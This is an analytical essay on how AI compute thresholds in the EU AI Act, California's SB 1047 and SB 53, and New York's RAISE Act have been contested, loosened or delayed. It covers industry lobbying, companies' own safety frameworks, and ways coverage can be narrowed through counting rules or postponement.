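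If forty models were above 10^25 FLOP and ten of those were above 10^26, raising the threshold to 10^26 would release thirty models at once, without anyone having to review them. Under a rebuttal procedure, a model would stay covered until its developer showed that it shouldn't be. Loosening would then require evidence for each model, though it would also take far more staff than changing a number.

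The chairs also suggested that the Commission announce it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models. This would loosen the rule without changing the 10^25 threshold.

In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft urged the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began in August 2025. Microsoft's entry in the German lobby register, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), shows that the company sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 23 June 2025.

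This request was modest if the threshold is meant to follow frontier compute, which grows fivefold a year. A threshold that had done so since GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have reached nearly 4 × 10^26 by the time of the request. But efficiency grows threefold a year, so a threshold that kept covering the same capabilities would have fallen to about 8.5 × 10^23. Article 51 requires the Commission to reflect the state of the art, so Microsoft's reading is a natural one.

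The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. The next month, its research arm published six studies of general-purpose models, covering compute thresholds among other topics, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change in April 2026, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Enforcement began that August, and the threshold was apparently still 10^25 in early December.

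Two of the EU's most powerful governments, one of the world's largest technology companies and several independent experts all wanted the threshold changed, but more than a year later it was still the same. Article 51 makes raising the threshold no harder than lowering it, so a one-way rule can't be the reason. The reversion point is a likelier explanation, because the old threshold stays in place if the Commission does nothing, while any new one would give somebody grounds to complain. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission didn't want to tie the threshold to its wider simplification of digital rules, where governments were readier to bargain. For the first year, developers also had less reason to push for a change, since the Commission couldn't yet fine them.

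### Stale numbers and unwanted duties

Some people who ask to change a threshold accept the duties and think the number is out of date, while others don't want the duties. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would still apply the duties to the most advanced models.

The drafting chairs easily pass this test, but Google (2023) did not when it commented on the draft AI Act. It opposed any tiers based on size, compute or data, and wanted general-purpose models to be regulated only when used for high-risk purposes. Google could not have been objecting to an outdated threshold, because the EU had not yet adopted one.

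AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models. The pause would have applied to models of every size, so this too was a request to escape the duties, at least temporarily. The Commission refused, and the duties started on time.

A threshold of 10^26 would still have covered the largest models of 2025, and Microsoft's paper accepted compute as an imperfect measure until tests of capability improve. But the company also wanted more time to implement the code and wanted the count to exclude compute spent on generating synthetic data. It argued that much of this data never reaches the final training run, and that nobody can work out how much compute went into the part that does.

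Leaving synthetic data out of the compute count can move a model below the threshold. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 4 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the 10^25 threshold. If only the training compute counted, the same model would be below it. The Commission kept synthetic data in the count.

German industry's position is harder to classify. The Federation of German Industries, or BDI (2026), complained that nobody had adjusted the threshold, so it seems to object that the number is outdated. It then asked for flexible criteria based on risks that no other regulation addresses. Those criteria could cover most frontier models or hardly any, depending on how officials read the other regulations.

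Some researchers also doubt the measure. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, told the Commission that training compute alone is a poor indicator of a model's risks or abilities and that developers could get around it. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a compute threshold can miss dangerous systems as well as cover harmless ones. If they are right, raising the threshold could exempt more harmless systems but would not catch the dangerous ones it already misses.

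| Who asked | Request | Kind of request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | No tiers based on compute | Escape from duties | The EU adopted a compute threshold |
| France and Germany, 2025 | A higher threshold | Mixed: an old number, and relief for local firms | No commitment by April 2026 |
| Code of Practice chairs, 2025 | An updated threshold and quick rebuttal | Stale number | No commitment by April 2026 |
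| Microsoft, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, without synthetic data | Mostly stale number, with a narrower count | Neither change before the duties began |
| 46 chief executives, 2025 | Two-year pause on model duties | Escape from duties | Refused |
| BDI, 2026 | Criteria based on risk; 24 more months for high-risk uses | Unclear on the threshold; delay on uses | Threshold unchanged; 12 or 16 more months for high-risk systems |

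### What companies wanted in California and New York

In the American states, companies mostly left 10^26 alone. They argued about whom the laws should cover and what those laws should require.

The first version of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others that performed about as well. Startups and investors feared that ordinary progress would eventually bring small companies under the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, dropped the performance test and added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. That condition weakened the amendment clause without anyone having to oppose the clause itself, because it would have stopped officials from tightening the rule by lowering the number of operations.

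OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill anyway. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and told Governor Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, supported it. In his veto message, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Most of the industry had criticised the threshold for the opposite reason, and presumably few of the companies that wanted a veto also wanted a law that covered smaller models.

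Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. It called the bill's 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point but worried that it might be too high to cover some powerful models. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with the EU's code or a federal agreement in place of the state's requirements. Trade groups that opposed the bill complained that it focused on large developers and left out smaller ones with capable models.

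New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 than the one that will take effect. After months of industry pressure, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The threshold stayed at 10^26. Hardly anyone was trying to change it, so a rule requiring a two-thirds vote to raise it would have done little to keep the law from being weakened.

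### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry also spent heavily to influence who writes these laws. Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. When Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, the committee made him its first target. Meta separately planned to spend about $65 million on state races.

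On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

None of these groups campaigned for a particular number of operations. Leading the Future wanted a single national framework in place of different state laws. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would make the amendment rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act irrelevant. The spending therefore affects thresholds mainly by influencing which legislators are elected. It is poor evidence of how companies would behave if a council rather than a legislature could change the number.

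### Companies' own thresholds

Large developers also set thresholds for themselves. In their safety frameworks, they describe dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. A company can usually amend its own framework without anyone else's agreement, so these frameworks help show which amendment rules developers choose when they are free to do so.

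OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions require evidence before the company loosens its requirements, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

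Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add only a little risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and push for government action.

Such clauses can lead one developer after another to weaken its safeguards. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with very weak safeguards. A second relaxes its own but keeps them slightly better than the first's. A third can then cite two rivals, instead of one, to justify doing the same. Each company has followed its framework, but the typical level of protection has fallen a long way because of one careless developer.

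Meta's 2025 framework reserves its highest risk category for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. If people can already get the same help from another company's model, a new one may not qualify, however capable it is. The AI Diffusion Rule also set its export threshold relative to existing models, by tying it to the best model with published weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It now separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any government would make the same one for loosening a treaty after someone else had broken it. No rule made the original promise hard to relax, so it lasted only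 as long as the company believed in it.

Frameworks have become stricter too. Anthropic has added thresholds over the years, and both it and OpenAI have applied stronger safeguards to models before they were sure the models needed them. But these companies also write the tests, and a developer can avoid changing a threshold by deciding that a model hasn't reached it.

Regulators now make such changes easier to see. Under the EU's code, a company that updates its framework has to record how and why in a changelog, and the framework must be at least state of the art. SB 53 gives large developers thirty days to publish a modified framework and justify the change. Neither rule makes thresholds harder to loosen than to tighten. The state-of-the-art requirement could restrain a single company that wanted weaker standards than the others, but it does much less if they all loosen their standards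 together.

### Postponing the duties

Article 7 of the EU AI Act limits what the Commission can remove from the list of high-risk uses, but lawmakers can avoid those limits by passing a new law. The German industry federation BDI wanted the Commission to remove some uses under Article 7. Instead, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for all the listed uses, and the Parliament and Council passed the delay as ordinary legislation.

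The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

There was a decent case for the delay, because companies were supposed to follow technical standards that didn't exist yet. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE pointed out in *AI omnibus* (2026) that several countries were still setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. BDI expected companies to need up to 35 standards, each taking at least a year to put into practice, and asked for 24 more months.

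The consumer organisation BEUC urged governments to oppose the delay, according to Agence Europe's *BEUC urges Member States not to back European Commission's digital simplification package*. But *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025), published the day before the Commission's proposal, reported that both countries backed the plan to ease AI and data rules.

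The Commission had first suggested that the duties for listed uses begin six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. BDI objected that this left companies unable to plan, and lawmakers set the start at December 2027. If the standards are ready in early 2027, companies will have most of a year when they could comply but don't have to.

A delay can also have permanent effects. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting them until it makes a significant change. Suppose a company first sells a hiring program in November 2027. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Under the delayed one, it can still sell that version in 2029 without complying. The sixteen-month delay therefore generally exempts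 every design first sold during it, until that design changes significantly. A drafter who makes a limit hard to loosen should require the same vote for delaying its start date and for exempting systems already on sale.

In the same law that postponed the duties, lawmakers banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. They also gave the Commission a new power to waive certain duties where product-safety law already covers the same matters, subject to the familiar condition that overall protection must not fall.

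Article 7 may still have been useful, because forcing a loosening through the legislature makes it slower and easier for opponents to see. The delay took almost eight months, and Parliament voted on it publicly in June (Council of the EU, 2026), whereas the Commission could have removed a use by itself, subject only to objections. This probably won't be the last attempt to loosen the Act. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels gained time but left the Act's excessive demands in place.

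### Other ways around the number

The Commission can also publish guidance that changes who is covered. The AI Act doesn't give a number for when a model counts as general-purpose, so officials suggested 10^22 FLOP in a 2025 working paper, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes. The final guidelines that July used 10^23, though AFME, which represents financial firms, had accepted the lower figure for the time being. The Commission thus raised its proposed threshold for the basic duties on general-purpose models tenfold within a few months, without the delegated act that Article 51 requires for changing the systemic-risk threshold.

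Developers can also try to raise a threshold in effect by changing how compute is counted for modified models. The draft guidelines would have added the compute used for a modification to the compute used for the original model, and Microsoft asked the Commission to remove this requirement. Pinsent Masons describes a separate test, which covers modifications that use more than a third of 10^25 FLOP. If only that test applied, a company could add 3 × 10^24 FLOP to another developer's model of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and avoid the stricter duties, although the finished model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

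A developer might also keep a model in-house. AI Frontiers says the AI Act doesn't cover models used only for a company's own research, because the Act regulates models on the EU market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to count on this. Whether the Act covers in-house models matters a lot for a one-way rule, since the most capable models are often unreleased.

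In the United States, federal law would be the largest loophole in a state's amendment rules. In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. If the provision had become law, California would have been unable to enforce its threshold, even if relaxing it required a supermajority.

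### Developers who ask for restraint

Developers don't always want looser rules. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. Anthropic promised to give these evaluators desks, laptops and the freedom to publish. Amodei also asked the American government to let competitors discuss safety without breaking antitrust law.

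This is more consistent with Anthropic's February decision than it first appears, because the company had stopped promising to hold back alone and was now asking for a way to do so jointly with others. It wasn't asking for a compute cap or a supermajority. Constantin points out that Europe already required much of what Amodei described, and that the Omnibus had not changed those duties.

Strict rules can also help the companies that call for them. If complying costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.05 percent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 10 percent from one that earns $50 million. A large developer might therefore welcome a low duty threshold because it burdens smaller rivals. By the same logic, Microsoft's request for 10^26 would have helped some of its competitors, so self-interest doesn't always lead developers to the position critics expect. A council shouldn't assume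 that developers who want tightening are public-spirited or that those who want loosening are wrong.

Companies also know things that officials need to learn when drafting thresholds. Microsoft pointed out that a firm modifying someone else's model may be unable to find out how much compute went into the original. It also said the draft guidelines could discourage safety updates. If a model took 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a safety update would take another 2 × 10^23, the update would push the model over the threshold, so the developer might skip it.

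Companies can afford to supply much more of this evidence than anyone else. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* puts Meta's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €10 million, and Microsoft's and Apple's at €7 million each. The Code of Practice chairs wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with pay high enough to attract experts from the leading developers. They also wanted a separate team to follow the frontier of AI development, because the existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that no one was responsible for doing so.
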